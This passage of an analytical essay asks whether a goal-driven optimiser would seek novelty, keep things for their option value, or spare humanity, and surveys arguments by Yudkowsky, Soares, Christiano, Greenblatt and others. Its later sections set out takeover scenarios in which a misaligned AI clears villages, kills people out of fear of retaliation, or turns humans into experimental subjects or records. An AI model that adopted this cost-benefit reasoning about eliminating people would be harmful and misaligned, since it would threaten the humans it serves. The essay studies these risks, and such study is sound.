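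In the discussion below the essay, Tim Tyler argued that boredom is a universal instrumental value. Tyler used "boredom" mainly to mean a tendency to avoid repeatedly sampling the same part of a search space, which any efficient searcher has while most of the space is unexplored. On this view, the paperclip maximiser stops being bored only because Yudkowsky chose an example in which the search ends. Yudkowsky later replied that ideal agents do converge on one solution to the exploration problem, but that it leads to a future we would find boring and worthless. Tyler saw no good reason to believe this.

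The two positions agree on more than it seems. Both expect an efficient agent to avoid repeating itself while it searches, and in the slot-machine example the agent does try something new when enough rounds remain. But "universal" is too strong a word for this habit, because an agent drops it once even the best remaining discovery isn't worth the effort. Humans get bored whether or not looking for something new is worthwhile.

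Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, built something close to Tyler's version of boredom into a learning program. They compare it to a game of catch. The catcher is rewarded for getting better at predicting the throws, and a throw it can already predict brings no more reward, so the thrower has to invent new ones. Agents with this form of boredom consistently learned better models of their surroundings than other curious agents. Boredom therefore helps an agent whose task is to learn, but an agent with some other task might not keep it after learning enough.

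Another reply is based on random search. A searcher that doesn't know where its target is can do well with many short moves and an occasional very long one, a pattern called a Lévy flight. Supporters cite fruit flies and coast guards as examples. They regard human boredom as an approximation of the best search method, and think a superintelligence would approximate it even better. But the randomness helps because the location is unknown, and a coast guard stops searching once it finds the missing boat. Searching randomly doesn't make repeated rescues in the same bay any more varied.

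The case for expecting an optimiser to keep seeking novelty is stronger if it always has new problems to solve. Some mathematical problems have no general method of solution, so a paperclip maximiser that needed to solve them might never run out of interesting work. It might also meet intelligent rivals who kept changing their tactics. But nobody knows whether the hard cases would matter for making paperclips, and a machine may be able to avoid them. In completely solved games, such as chess endings with few pieces, the best play often consists of baffling moves that illustrate no general idea, and a program with the full table of moves only has to look them up.

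An agent may also vary what it does for reasons unrelated to discovery. A farmer who already knows how each crop grows may still rotate them because it is better for the soil. *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) finds that, in a mathematical model of loss-averse agents, the best strategy can involve switching between options indefinitely even when there is nothing to learn. This kind of variation continues as long as the reason for it does, but it need not involve anything new.

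The economist Robin Hanson questioned the human side of the argument, observing that many people are happy to win in the same way year after year, as long as the money and status keep coming. They may want a new car every year because it shows that they are doing well, not because it teaches them anything. Another participant answered that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, and that the people who lead them would find real sameness unbearable. Other participants pointed out that some players enjoy thousands of rounds of *Mario Kart*, while others need each new *Final Fantasy*.

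Experiments give Yudkowsky some support. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* describes three in which participants reported more boredom when their surroundings contained little useful information, and explored more when they were more bored. Human boredom therefore seems to track learning, at least in a laboratory. The experiments do not show whether people want the information for its own sake, and are compatible with Hanson's view of new cars. If Hanson is right, people have less reason to mind a repetitive future, but Yudkowsky's prediction about the paperclip maximiser still holds.

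### Getting there sooner by ignoring the goal

So far, novelty has been useful only as a source of information about the objective. Lehman and Stanley found in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that a search can sometimes do better by ignoring the objective. They worked with evolutionary algorithms, which keep the highest-scoring candidates, make altered copies of them and repeat. The score normally measures progress towards a goal, but in novelty search it measures only how different a candidate's behaviour is from that of earlier candidates.

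*NOVELEAT*, a student paper that builds on the method, gives the formula. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours on record:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summing over the k nearest behaviours μᵢ

Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres scores 0.5, while one that stops at 9 metres scores 6.5.

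Novelty search can help in a maze whose exit is just behind a wall, where the only route to the exit starts by leading away from it. If robots are scored by how close they get to the exit, the highest scorers crowd against the wall, and any that set off in the right direction score worse and die out. Novelty search soon stops rewarding robots for reaching the wall because so many have already been there. In Lehman and Stanley's tests on navigating mazes and teaching a two-legged robot to walk, novelty search significantly outperformed searching for the objective.

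*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a small change in the score indicates whether a candidate is on the right track. A paperclip maximiser that adjusts its wire-bender can measure each improvement. But early steps towards an entirely new source of power may produce no extra clips, so it might do well to collect unusual devices for a while.

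But novelty search has an advantage only until a robot finds the way out. After that, an agent that wants to leave the maze quickly should take the same route every time, whereas one that wants novelty would never take it again. If the way to the exit had been a straight corridor, novelty search would have wasted time in the side rooms. The robots that crowded against the wall were also not optimisers in the sense used here, because they could not foresee that the path was blocked, even though they had a score that rose as they approached the exit. An optimiser that knew its score was misleading could use novelty search until it found a better method.

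### Agents that want to know

Designers can also make curiosity the objective. Orseau proposed several knowledge-seeking agents, which do not have to balance exploration against exploitation because exploration is their only objective. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes three of them. The Shannon and Square agents both prefer observations they had considered improbable, and differ only in how they score those observations. The Kullback–Leibler agent gets its reward from information gain, meaning a reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in.

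In a world without chance, seeking surprise and seeking knowledge are largely the same aim, because an observation can surprise the agent only if it rules out a possibility. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent can be surprised without learning anything about how the world works. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin gives one bit per toss even if the agent already knows it is fair.

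| What the agent watches | Total surprise in 100 tosses | Total information gained |
|---|---|---|
| A coin it knows to be fair | 100 bits | 0 bits |
| A coin that always lands the same way up, but it does not know which | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An agent that seeks surprising observations would prefer to watch a fair coin, and could do so forever. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates this in a simulated grid with a source of random noise next to the starting point. The surprise-seeking Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring to watch the noise. The Kullback–Leibler agent ignored it and explored normally.

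In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show that several other kinds of curiosity can go wrong in a similar way. In their example, a machine has an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, an agent can inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, but this leaves a display permanently dark. If the agent skips the inspection, it can play with the display instead. Pressing the display's buttons produces colours at random and digits that the agent can control, and the agent already knows the rules for both.

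An agent that wants to learn about the machine should inspect it, since the agent can work out for itself what the display would have done. Agents that want rarely seen observations play with the display instead, provided the game lasts at least 64 steps. So do agents that want surprise or influence over what they observe. Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain avoids this fault when there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent gives each a nonzero probability, and later gains count as much as earlier ones.

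An agent that wanted surprise might prefer a screen full of static to a forest, because static takes up less room and never becomes predictable. An agent that wanted information would study the forest closely, but only until it had learned what it could. If it began with 1,024 equally likely theories about how the forest works, it could gain at most 10 bits, because each bit halves the number of theories left. After that, it would have nothing more to learn from the forest. If some of the theories differed only about what happens after a fire, it might burn the forest to test them. For the same reasons, curiosity might not lead an AI to keep people around.

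An agent would want the forest for its living variety only if its objective mentioned living things, for example by rewarding each kind of animal it had not seen before. The forest would then no longer be something the objective does not mention. Even so, the agent might not keep the owls, because it has already seen them and could use their space to breed something new.

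## Keeping things in case they are needed later

A paperclip maximiser may have learned everything about a forest that it can use now, but it doesn't know what it will need in twenty years. If it fells the last tree of a species and later discovers a use for that species, it won't be able to bring it back.

Economists took up this problem in the 1970s, mainly with wild land in mind. The classic sources are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). They argue that when a loss is permanent and more information will come with time, waiting has a value of its own, called option value. Another paper by Henry, *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace every uncertain quantity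 with its average choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not risk-averse.

### What waiting is worth

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a choice over two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now or keep it. Development is permanent, but a planner who keeps the land can still develop it in the second period. By then the planner will know K, the later benefit of keeping the land, and D, the later benefit of developing it, both of which are uncertain today.

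A planner who chooses after learning K and D expects a second-period benefit of E[max(K, D)]. One who settles the second choice in advance can expect only the larger of the two averages. The difference is the option value:

E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

Option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, is never negative, for the same reason that free information never lowers expected utility. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, unlike an older concept with the same name, which can be negative. Fisher shows that the same formula applies to a firm deciding when to build a factory. The firm gains from postponing only because it will learn something while it can still change its decision.

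Suppose a rare kind of tree grows in one corner of the forest. The paperclip maximiser can burn the grove now as fuel for 1 million clips, or spend a year testing whether the resin stops its machines from rusting. With probability 0.2, the resin works and is worth 10 million clips. Otherwise, the maximiser burns the grove a year late for 0.9 million clips, because some of the wood has rotted.

EU(burn now) = 1 million

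EU(wait) = 0.2 × 10 million + 0.8 × 0.9 million = 2.72 million

The machine waits, but it would burn the grove at once if the resin had only a 0.5% chance of working, because waiting would then be worth about 0.95 million. The break-even chance is about 1.1%.

Not all of the 2.72 million is option value, since a one-in-five chance of 10 million is attractive even without a test. Lowering the chance to 0.05 makes the option value easier to isolate. If the machine waited without the test, it would have to choose blindly between the resin, worth an expected 0.5 million clips, and late fuel, worth 0.9 million. Burning the grove now beats both. With the test, waiting is worth 1.355 million, so the machine keeps the grove for the year. The option value is the difference between 1.355 million and 0.9 million, or 0.455 million clips, and without it the machine would burn the trees now.

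The chance that a grove will be needed later may protect it only for a while. Even when that chance is 0.2, the test finds no use for it four times in five, and the grove burns a year later.

The machine's third choice could be to give up 0.1 million clips to make a record of the trees, perhaps a complete chemical analysis, that would let it produce the resin without them.

EU(record, then burn now) = 1 million − 0.1 million + 0.2 × 10 million = 2.9 million

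This is better than waiting, so the record survives and the trees do not.

| Chance that the resin works | Burn now | Wait for the test | Record, then burn now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 2.72 | 2.90 |

Values are in millions of clips. At the lowest chance, the machine keeps neither the trees nor the record. At the two higher chances, it keeps the information. The living grove was useful to the machine only as a way of storing that information.

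### Which losses are permanent

Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, distinguish permanent from temporary losses in a way that an optimiser could use. An animal's death is irreversible, but its species can replace it unless the last breeding pair dies, which destroys the genetic information needed to produce more. To show what such information can be worth, they cite a wild perennial grass related to corn, found in a remote part of Mexico slated for development. American farmers spent about $150 a hectare each year preparing and sowing 28 million hectares of corn. A perennial hybrid might save them around $4 billion a year, though Fisher and Krutilla call the figure highly conjectural.

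They also point out that often only one of the options can be reversed. A country that keeps Yellowstone's geysers as a park can later change the law and build a power station. If it builds the power station first, pumping out the hot water eventually stops the geysers for good.

Burning coal is also irreversible, but *Reflections on Irreversibility* (Fisher 2000) distinguishes it from losing the Grand Canyon. People value the canyon directly and may find no good substitute for it, whereas coal is only an input to electricity, and many other inputs would do. Fisher and Krutilla compare lovers of wilderness to art collectors, who will pay far less for a painting they suspect is a forgery, however expert. The distinction is a good one for people, but it counts against preserving the forest when the agent is a paperclip maximiser. For that agent, everything its objective does not mention is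 an input, like coal, so it would accept any substitute for the forest that made as many paperclips.

People also have reason to keep their options open because they don't know what they or their descendants will want. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives option value from this uncertainty about future preferences, and finds that it can be a powerful motive for conservation. An agent with a fixed objective doesn't have this uncertainty. The paperclip maximiser knows it will still want clips in a century, even if it is unsure how it will make them.

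Even when a loss is permanent and the agent expects to learn more, option value need not favour keeping the thing. One reason is that spending on protection can also be irreversible. Fisher discusses climate policy, where greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time but money spent on cutting emissions may also be impossible to recover, so the prospect of learning more can favour either cutting emissions now or waiting. If the grove needed an expensive firebreak, the machine would have a reason to delay building it. Another reason is that the agent may be able to learn only by doing the damage. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the case for caution can then disappear, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. If the only way to test the resin were to fell the whole grove, the machine would gain nothing by waiting.

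### The cake and the restaurant

So far the machine has kept things because they might turn out to be useful. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue more broadly that pursuing any instrumental goal comes with built-in care for many other things.

Their first example is a person whose only terminal goal is to bake one chocolate cake. It doesn't matter to that goal if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But the baker has no cocoa powder, so getting some becomes an instrumental goal. If the oven melts during that errand, or the eggs break in the rush, the baker can't make the cake. The goal of getting cocoa therefore has an unspoken condition that the baker not make the other steps much harder.

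The condition follows from expected utility. Suppose that rushing gives the baker a 99% chance of getting the cocoa but a 20% chance of breaking the eggs, while taking care gives a 95% chance of getting the cocoa and a 1% chance of breaking the eggs. Rushing is the better way to get cocoa, but it leads to a cake only 79% of the time. Taking care leads to one 94% of the time, so the baker takes care.

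The second example is a chef whose terminal goal is the long-term success of a restaurant. For this chef, baking a cake for a customer is itself an instrumental goal. Nobody knows what later customers will order, so the chef preserves option value by not wasting ingredients or damaging tools that a future dish might need. Other chefs share the kitchen, so a chef who moves the eggs should put them where the others will look, or tell them. Wentworth and Lorell's chef also leaves clean plates and counter space for colleagues, and even wipes down a counter for them, because their dishes serve the restaurant too. This is the opposite of the usual worry about convergent instrumental goals, which is that an agent will seize whatever helps with most goals.

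All this seems right, but it is also true of a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an agent that uses up everything else. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* describes a maximiser that wants to lay rails to carry titanium for space probes, which it would use to get matter under its control. It pursues each subgoal without spoiling the goals above it, so it would not build a second superintelligence that cared only about laying track. According to the page, every competent agent must coordinate its goals in this way, since otherwise it couldn't win a game of Go or cross a room without tangling its limbs.

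### From one's own subgoals to everyone's

Wentworth and Lorell grant that their chef might be fine with harming a taxi driver in another city. They hope to address this by appealing to resources that nearly all goals require. If clean plates, counter space and money are the only important ones in the restaurant, an agent that avoids interfering with anyone's access to them will mostly avoid interfering with anyone's plans, whatever its terminal goal is. If this extends to the whole world, the agent would leave room for other people's goals in general.

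Needing the same resources gives agents a reason to leave them for each other only if they also share goals. A chef loses nothing by leaving a plate for another chef, because both work for the same restaurant. But if a taxi driver takes the plate home, the restaurant has one plate fewer, so the chef's reason for sparing plates is also a reason to keep them from the driver. Likewise, agents with different goals will compete for resources that are useful for almost any goal.

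Max Harms, who works on how to build AI systems that accept correction, argued in a published reply that the other chefs in the story want what the first chef wants, and that two agents who know they share a goal would naturally coordinate, whether or not that goal is instrumental. Harms also asked what had happened to the restaurant's owner, who would normally steer the chefs towards their shared goal.

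Keeping things for later use also fails to protect things that only outsiders need. One commenter observed that the chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Another recalled a camping trip on which a friend played loud dance music at night. The friends thought it harmless because there were no people for hundreds of metres, but the commenter worried about the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees. The friends wanted to dance and had no use for quiet, so their own plans gave them no reason to preserve it.

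One suggestion in the same discussion is that a machine with too many plans to coordinate directly could run an imaginary market, with prices for iron ore, robot hours and even permission to pollute. Each plan would pay for whatever it took from the others, and so would avoid needless damage. But in a paperclip maximiser's market, every buyer is a plan for making paperclips. A nesting hole would have a price only if one of those plans needed it, and the owls' need for it would not affect that price.

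Suppose a short cut across the neighbour's flower bed raised the baker's chance of making a cake from 94.05% to 94.1%. The baker would still protect the eggs, but would trample the flowers for that small increase.

### Doing without terminal goals

Wentworth and Lorell's boldest proposal is to build a mind with no terminal goal. A mind has to handle instrumental goals anyway, so perhaps its highest goals could be instrumental too, and it could stay out of the way of the subgoals that most agents share. They expect such a mind to be corrigible, which roughly means that it would let people correct it or shut it down, and to make its behaviour predictable and easy to inspect. They offer this as a direction for research, and suggest training a system to solve problems alongside many copies of itself to see what happens.

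Harms predicted that an agent of this kind would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for almost any goal, and saw no reason for it to share them. The reply was that the constraints forbid this conversion wherever it would interfere with the subgoals of a wide variety of agents, and that any batteries the agent built would be readily available to others.

That reply rescues the proposal by giving the agent an objective that mentions what other agents need, since the agent now ranks outcomes by how well their plans can go ahead. This may be a good objective to build, but the agent is then considerate because its designers put that in its objective, and they would still have to settle whose plans count. One sympathetic commenter thought the idea might at least let designers aim for a broad range of acceptable goals instead of a single exact one, which seems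 a fair description of what it could achieve.

If the agent really had no terminal goal, it is hard to see what its instrumental goals would be for. Another commenter pictured goals as points with arrows leading to the goals they serve. If there are finitely many goals and none of them is terminal, the arrows have to form a loop. For example, the agent might build robots to make the batteries that the robots run on. It would then have no reason to keep a forest unless the forest helped supply robots or batteries.

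Harms expected an agent that strictly obeyed the constraints to be paralysed, because almost everything is useful to someone. Even among allies, the constraints cannot be absolute. For example, a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation stops every other chef from cooking, and may be right to do so. The corrigible agent Harms describes avoids paralysis by checking with the person it works for, but an agent that merely respects common subgoals might not have such a person.

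Other replies were about conflict. In war or law enforcement, an agent can gain by wrecking an opponent's subgoals, and weapons such as bombs destroy much else too. An agent with a decisive advantage over everyone else also no longer has to treat their goals as constraints. This last objection is strong against an agent that respects others only because it needs their cooperation, but weaker against one whose objective includes their plans, since becoming powerful doesn't by itself change what an agent wants.

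### What option value protects, and for how long

An optimiser with a fixed objective has reason to keep a thing in reserve only if that thing might help achieve the objective later. Possible usefulness is not reason enough if many other things might work equally well.

Suppose the forest holds a hundred kinds of rare tree. Each has an independent 5% chance of producing the resin, and one success is all the machine needs. The other numbers are as before. When the machine has already decided to keep k kinds, one more is decisive only if it has the resin and none of the k does, which has probability

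0.05 × 0.95ᵏ

This chance falls below the break-even level of 1.1% once k reaches 30. The machine keeps 30 kinds for testing, which gives it a 79% chance of finding the resin, and burns the other 70 immediately. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated an upper bound on what one more species is worth to drug companies searching for new medicines. The bound was modest even under favourable assumptions, and slightly different assumptions made the value drastically lower.

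The economist Martin Weitzman treated species as libraries in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019). In the paper, Noah must choose which species to protect because his ark is too small for all of them. If a library holds only books that other libraries also have, no text is lost when that library is destroyed. An optimiser short of space would favour a library with unique books, but would not keep even that one if it could copy the books with few resources.

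Whether the trees survive depends heavily on how well the comparison with books holds up. Sayre (2017) objects that nobody can archive or copy a living species like a text, even with gene sequencing, and that species may be more like manuscripts than printed books. In the original example, with a 20% chance that the resin works, the record has to preserve at least 91% of the resin's value to be better than keeping the grove. Keeping the grove would also be better than making a complete record that took more than 0.28 million clips to make. A tree with complicated chemistry might therefore be worth keeping alive rather than recording, and so might a whole ecosystem whose parts depend on one another in ways nobody has worked out.

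But the test gets harder to pass as the machine improves. Better instruments make records cheaper and more complete, and a synthetic rust-proofing would make the resin worthless even if it worked. A shorter future has the same effect. Suppose the 10 million clips would come from saving half a million a year over the factory's last 20 years. If only two years were left after the test, a working resin would save just 1 million, and waiting would be worth

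0.2 × 1 million + 0.8 × 0.9 million = 0.92 million

With so little time left to use the answer, the machine would burn the grove without running the test.

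## Whether it would keep human beings

A machine that burns a grove because it has no time left to use the resin might still treat people differently. People can bargain and fight back, they behave in more complicated ways than trees, and they built the machine. Some have argued from each of these facts that an optimiser would keep human beings even if its objective hardly mentioned them or left them out.

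### Trade and its hidden premise

Hall (2007) argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to gain from trade. Waser (2008) called ethics "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". Both thought that cooperation, like acquiring resources and self-preservation, is a convergent instrumental goal because it helps with most other goals.

The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage supports them. An agent that is better than its partner at making everything can still gain from trade, because the gain depends on how much of one thing each side gives up to make another. Suppose the paperclip maximiser needs wire and shipping crates, and there is a village beside the forest.

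| | Hours to make a coil of wire | Hours to make a crate |
|---|---|---|
| One production line | 1 | 1 |
| One villager | 10 | 2 |

The maximiser's production line is ten times as fast as the villager at making wire but only twice as fast at making crates. If the maximiser trades one coil of wire for two of the villager's crates, it uses an hour of production-line time on the coil and saves two hours on crates. The villager spends four hours on the crates and gets a coil that would have taken ten. If the village spends 1,000 hours a week making crates for this trade, it exchanges 500 crates for 250 coils, and the maximiser gains 250 hours of production-line time.

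But this compares trading with the villagers only to ignoring them, not to getting rid of them and using their land. A production line on the site of the village would run 168 hours a week, so if there were room for only one, the maximiser would do better to keep trading. If there were room for ten, clearing the village would gain 1,680 hours a week, and the maximiser would do it unless the villagers' resistance took up more than 1,430 hours a week.

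Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* makes this objection using two countries that trade hot dogs and buns. Ricardo's arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. It does not show that Europeans who reached the Americas would get richer by trading with the inhabitants than by taking their land, which could be worth more than their labour. It also does not show that trade pays enough to live on. If the villagers had no other income and needed goods worth 300 coils a week, they would still starve even though they gained from every swap.

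Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people keep cows partly because nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's matter into something more useful. He notes that the horse population fell dramatically after cars arrived, and argues that a sufficiently capable AI would similarly stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

The argument from trade works only if the agent can't do better by taking what its partner has. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that agents in their regional model cooperate only while this is true. They consider it a reasonable assumption as long as the machine is not much more powerful than the whole human race. An agent with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage would not need to trade, and it would have little reason to keep the human region liveable.

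Defenders of trade can reply that power may grow gradually, so that AIs have to compromise with people and with one another for a long time. The AIs might meanwhile come to depend on laws that also protect human property. This is a good reason to expect cooperation from an agent with many equals, especially if robbing people would make its other partners nervous. But the protection comes from the balance of power, and an optimiser would keep checking whether that balance had changed.

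### Whether curiosity would protect people

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, is optimistic for a different reason. Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes an early version of his argument. Musk said that an AI that tries to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

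Musk still holds this view. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* quotes him as saying that "maximally curious AI is the safest AI". Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) presents, in Chinese, his October 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson. In it, Musk argued that a curious AI would see human civilisation as a valuable example of evolution. He expected a superintelligence to watch people from a distance without trying to rule them, roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

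The argument assumes that the AI wants understanding above all else, that people are more interesting than anything else it could do with the same resources, and that leaving them free is the best way to learn from them. Alexander objects mainly to the last assumption, because many scientists are curious about fruit flies and their research usually harms the flies.

A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, so it could let half the population flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might keep people in tanks. Alexander observes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of extremely contented rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to testing how long rats struggle before drowning. Yudkowsky and Soares agree in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online companion to their 2025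 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that valued truth above all would be lethal, because healthy, happy and free people are not an especially efficient way to produce truths.

What the agent would keep depends on what it wants to know. Captives are better than free people for controlled experiments, because the experimenter can change one condition at a time. Simulations are better when the agent wants to run the same history thousands of times with small changes. Alexander suggests that a superintelligence might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then rely on simulations. If crude simulations answered its questions, the simulated people could be as simple as the citizens of a city-building game. Once it had no more questions about people, it could keep only records of them.

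Free people are the best subjects for studying how a civilisation develops when nobody interferes with it, and Musk's nature reserve would suit that study well. There is only one human history, and a simulation accurate enough to predict its next thousand years might need so much detail that watching the real thing would be easier. This seems to be the best reply to Alexander, and it gives a curious agent a reason to leave some people alone for a while.

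Curiosity about human beings might not be a reason to leave all of them alone. To estimate what share of human beings would make a certain choice, a random sample of 10,000 people gives a margin of error of about one percentage point. Using eight billion people would reduce the margin to about a thousandth of a point, but they would take up 800,000 times as much room. Some questions, such as how large economies behave, require a whole society, but an agent could decide that one continent was enough. It might also get curious about a different species. Alexander asks whether intelligent lizard-people would start to seem more interesting after a thousand years of studying humans.

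Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly this kind of curiosity. Rewarding curious-looking behaviour might produce an AI that explores jungles and distant moons during training but whose actual goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or the AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate what it is studying. Researchers have the same difficulty with any goal, but some slightly wrong versions of curiosity would be especially bad for whatever the AI studies.

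In December 2026 Musk gave a separate reason for keeping people. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), he doubts that a digital superintelligence would necessarily be resilient enough to stay reliable, and thinks that people, who cope well with conditions on Earth, could act as a safeguard. Because this argument rests on people's usefulness, they would have to be a better safeguard than the alternatives. A paperclip maximiser could instead protect against a breakdown by burying spare copies of itself in several deep mines. Unlike human survivors, those copies would still have the goal of making paperclips.

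### How little it would cost to spare the Earth

An AI might also spare people because doing so would take very little energy. An AI that enclosed the Sun would give up only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap to keep the Earth lit, and it could keep people alive with much less. Yudkowsky estimates that a human body uses 100 watts and that all people together use 800 gigawatts, which is around one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

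For an AI that can travel to other stars, saving time matters more than sunlight. The fastest way to build its first spacecraft might be to cover the Earth in factories and make it uninhabitable. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guesses in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* that keeping the planet liveable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, and the philosopher Toby Ord has calculated how much is lost to a delay. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) gives Ord's figure as about one part in five billion of the reachable universe for each year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion.

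Christiano concludes that very slight concern for people would outweigh such a small gain. He thinks AI preferences will probably be too messy for anyone to be confident that they contain no such concern. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people happily spend more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

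Yudkowsky objects that an optimiser would not keep human beings merely because doing so took few resources. Bernard Arnault, the billionaire who would not give a stranger $77, can afford a $77 biscuit, but whether he buys one depends almost entirely on whether he wants it. If he gave $77 to one random project after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible projects than that.

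This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system alone protects the Earth. It is less convincing against Christiano, who thinks the AI would also have to care about people. People are not a random item among the things an AI might care about, because they created it and it has interacted with them. Developers also train AI systems to imitate humans and to seem kind to them.

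Yudkowsky thinks that human kindness came from a long series of accidents that machine learning would not repeat. For example, humans needed to trade favours, and they understood one another by putting themselves in the other person's place. Christiano answers that a list of ten separate causes makes kindness seem less of a fluke. If each contributed a little, a mind with a different history might well have a few causes of its own. He grants that this is guesswork from a single example, but thinks the chance that such a mind would be kind is closer to 50% than to zero. That seems reasonable, since nobody has shown that the human causes were unusually favourable.

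Soares's more difficult objection is that there are many ways to care slightly about weaker creatures, and few of them leave those creatures alive and well. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. Soares doubts that even humans simply want to satisfy other creatures' preferences. If humans met a young alien civilisation, they would probably teach it about friendship instead of giving it whatever it asked for. Similarly, people who preserve a wilderness might alter it to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

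Suppose an agent values human survival as much as a millionth of its resources, and sparing people would use a billionth. It could instead use the same amount to replace them with humanlike creatures of its own design. If its concern is for anything sufficiently like a human, it might value the new creatures 1% more. The table shows the net gain from each choice, in billionths of the agent's resources.

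| What the agent does | It cares about these particular people | It cares about anything like them |
|---|---|---|
| Uses everything for its main goal | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the people | 999 | 999 |
| Replaces them with its own design | −1 | 1,009 |

In both columns, the concern is a thousand times larger than the share of resources needed to spare the Earth, but the people survive only in the first. Christiano answers that humans do care, a little, about actual cows getting what those cows want, and not just about having attractive cow-shaped objects around. Whether an AI would have that kind of concern therefore matters more than whether sparing the Earth would take a billionth or a trillionth of its resources.

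Soares's essay is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He allows that humanity might end up with a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo, but he thinks that making a highly capable AI care even a tiny bit, in the right way, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies that nobody would survive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects fewer deaths. He guesses that if misaligned AIs seized power, about half of the people now living would die, with a 25% chance that nobody survived. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either from their own preferences or because somebody else rewarded them for it. He gives such a motive about a 20% chance of failing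 to stop industrial growth from killing most people, so the chance that it exists and succeeds is roughly 70% (0.85 × 0.8).

A slight motive to keep human beings could fail if the AI were so impatient that a month's delay would lose it far more than a billionth of what it wanted. It could also fail if several AIs were racing for territory, because a few days might then decide who got a large share. And an AI might never get round to acting on the motive. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work.

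Even if an AI's slight concern for people kept them alive, it might save very little else. The AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. Slight concern also does little to protect people during the takeover itself, when killing them might improve the AI's chances of winning. Greenblatt says the numbers are low-effort guesses, and others who accept his framework get different ones. One reader who replied to the notes could not go above 15% for the chance that an AI would care even a little.

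### Retaliation, deals and simulations

An AI with no concern for people might still hesitate to kill them, perhaps because it fears retaliation. As long as people can do serious damage, this fear favours trade by making force riskier. But Soares argues that fear can also motivate an AI to kill. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, and getting rid of them could be easier than watching them for ever. Somebody replied that several superintelligent guards for every human being would take much less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. Fear therefore seems most dangerous for people when the AI is strong enough to attack them but too weak to guard them easily.

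The AI might also keep humans in case somebody more powerful, such as aliens, would disapprove of their destruction or pay to get them back. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would keep scans of human brains to sell to aliens. It would not need to keep the people as well, so this is another case where a record could replace the original.

People could also offer the AI a deal before it tries to take over. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of seizing everything and will get nothing if it fails. People promise it 1% of all future resources if it admits its real goals and cooperates, and it trusts them. A paperclip maximiser would refuse, because it values a 30% chance of everything more than a guaranteed 1%. It would accept only if its chance of success were below 1%. An agent that wanted a hundred paperclips would accept, since 1% of future resources is more than enough to make them. Greenblatt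 adds that impatient AIs are more likely to accept deals.

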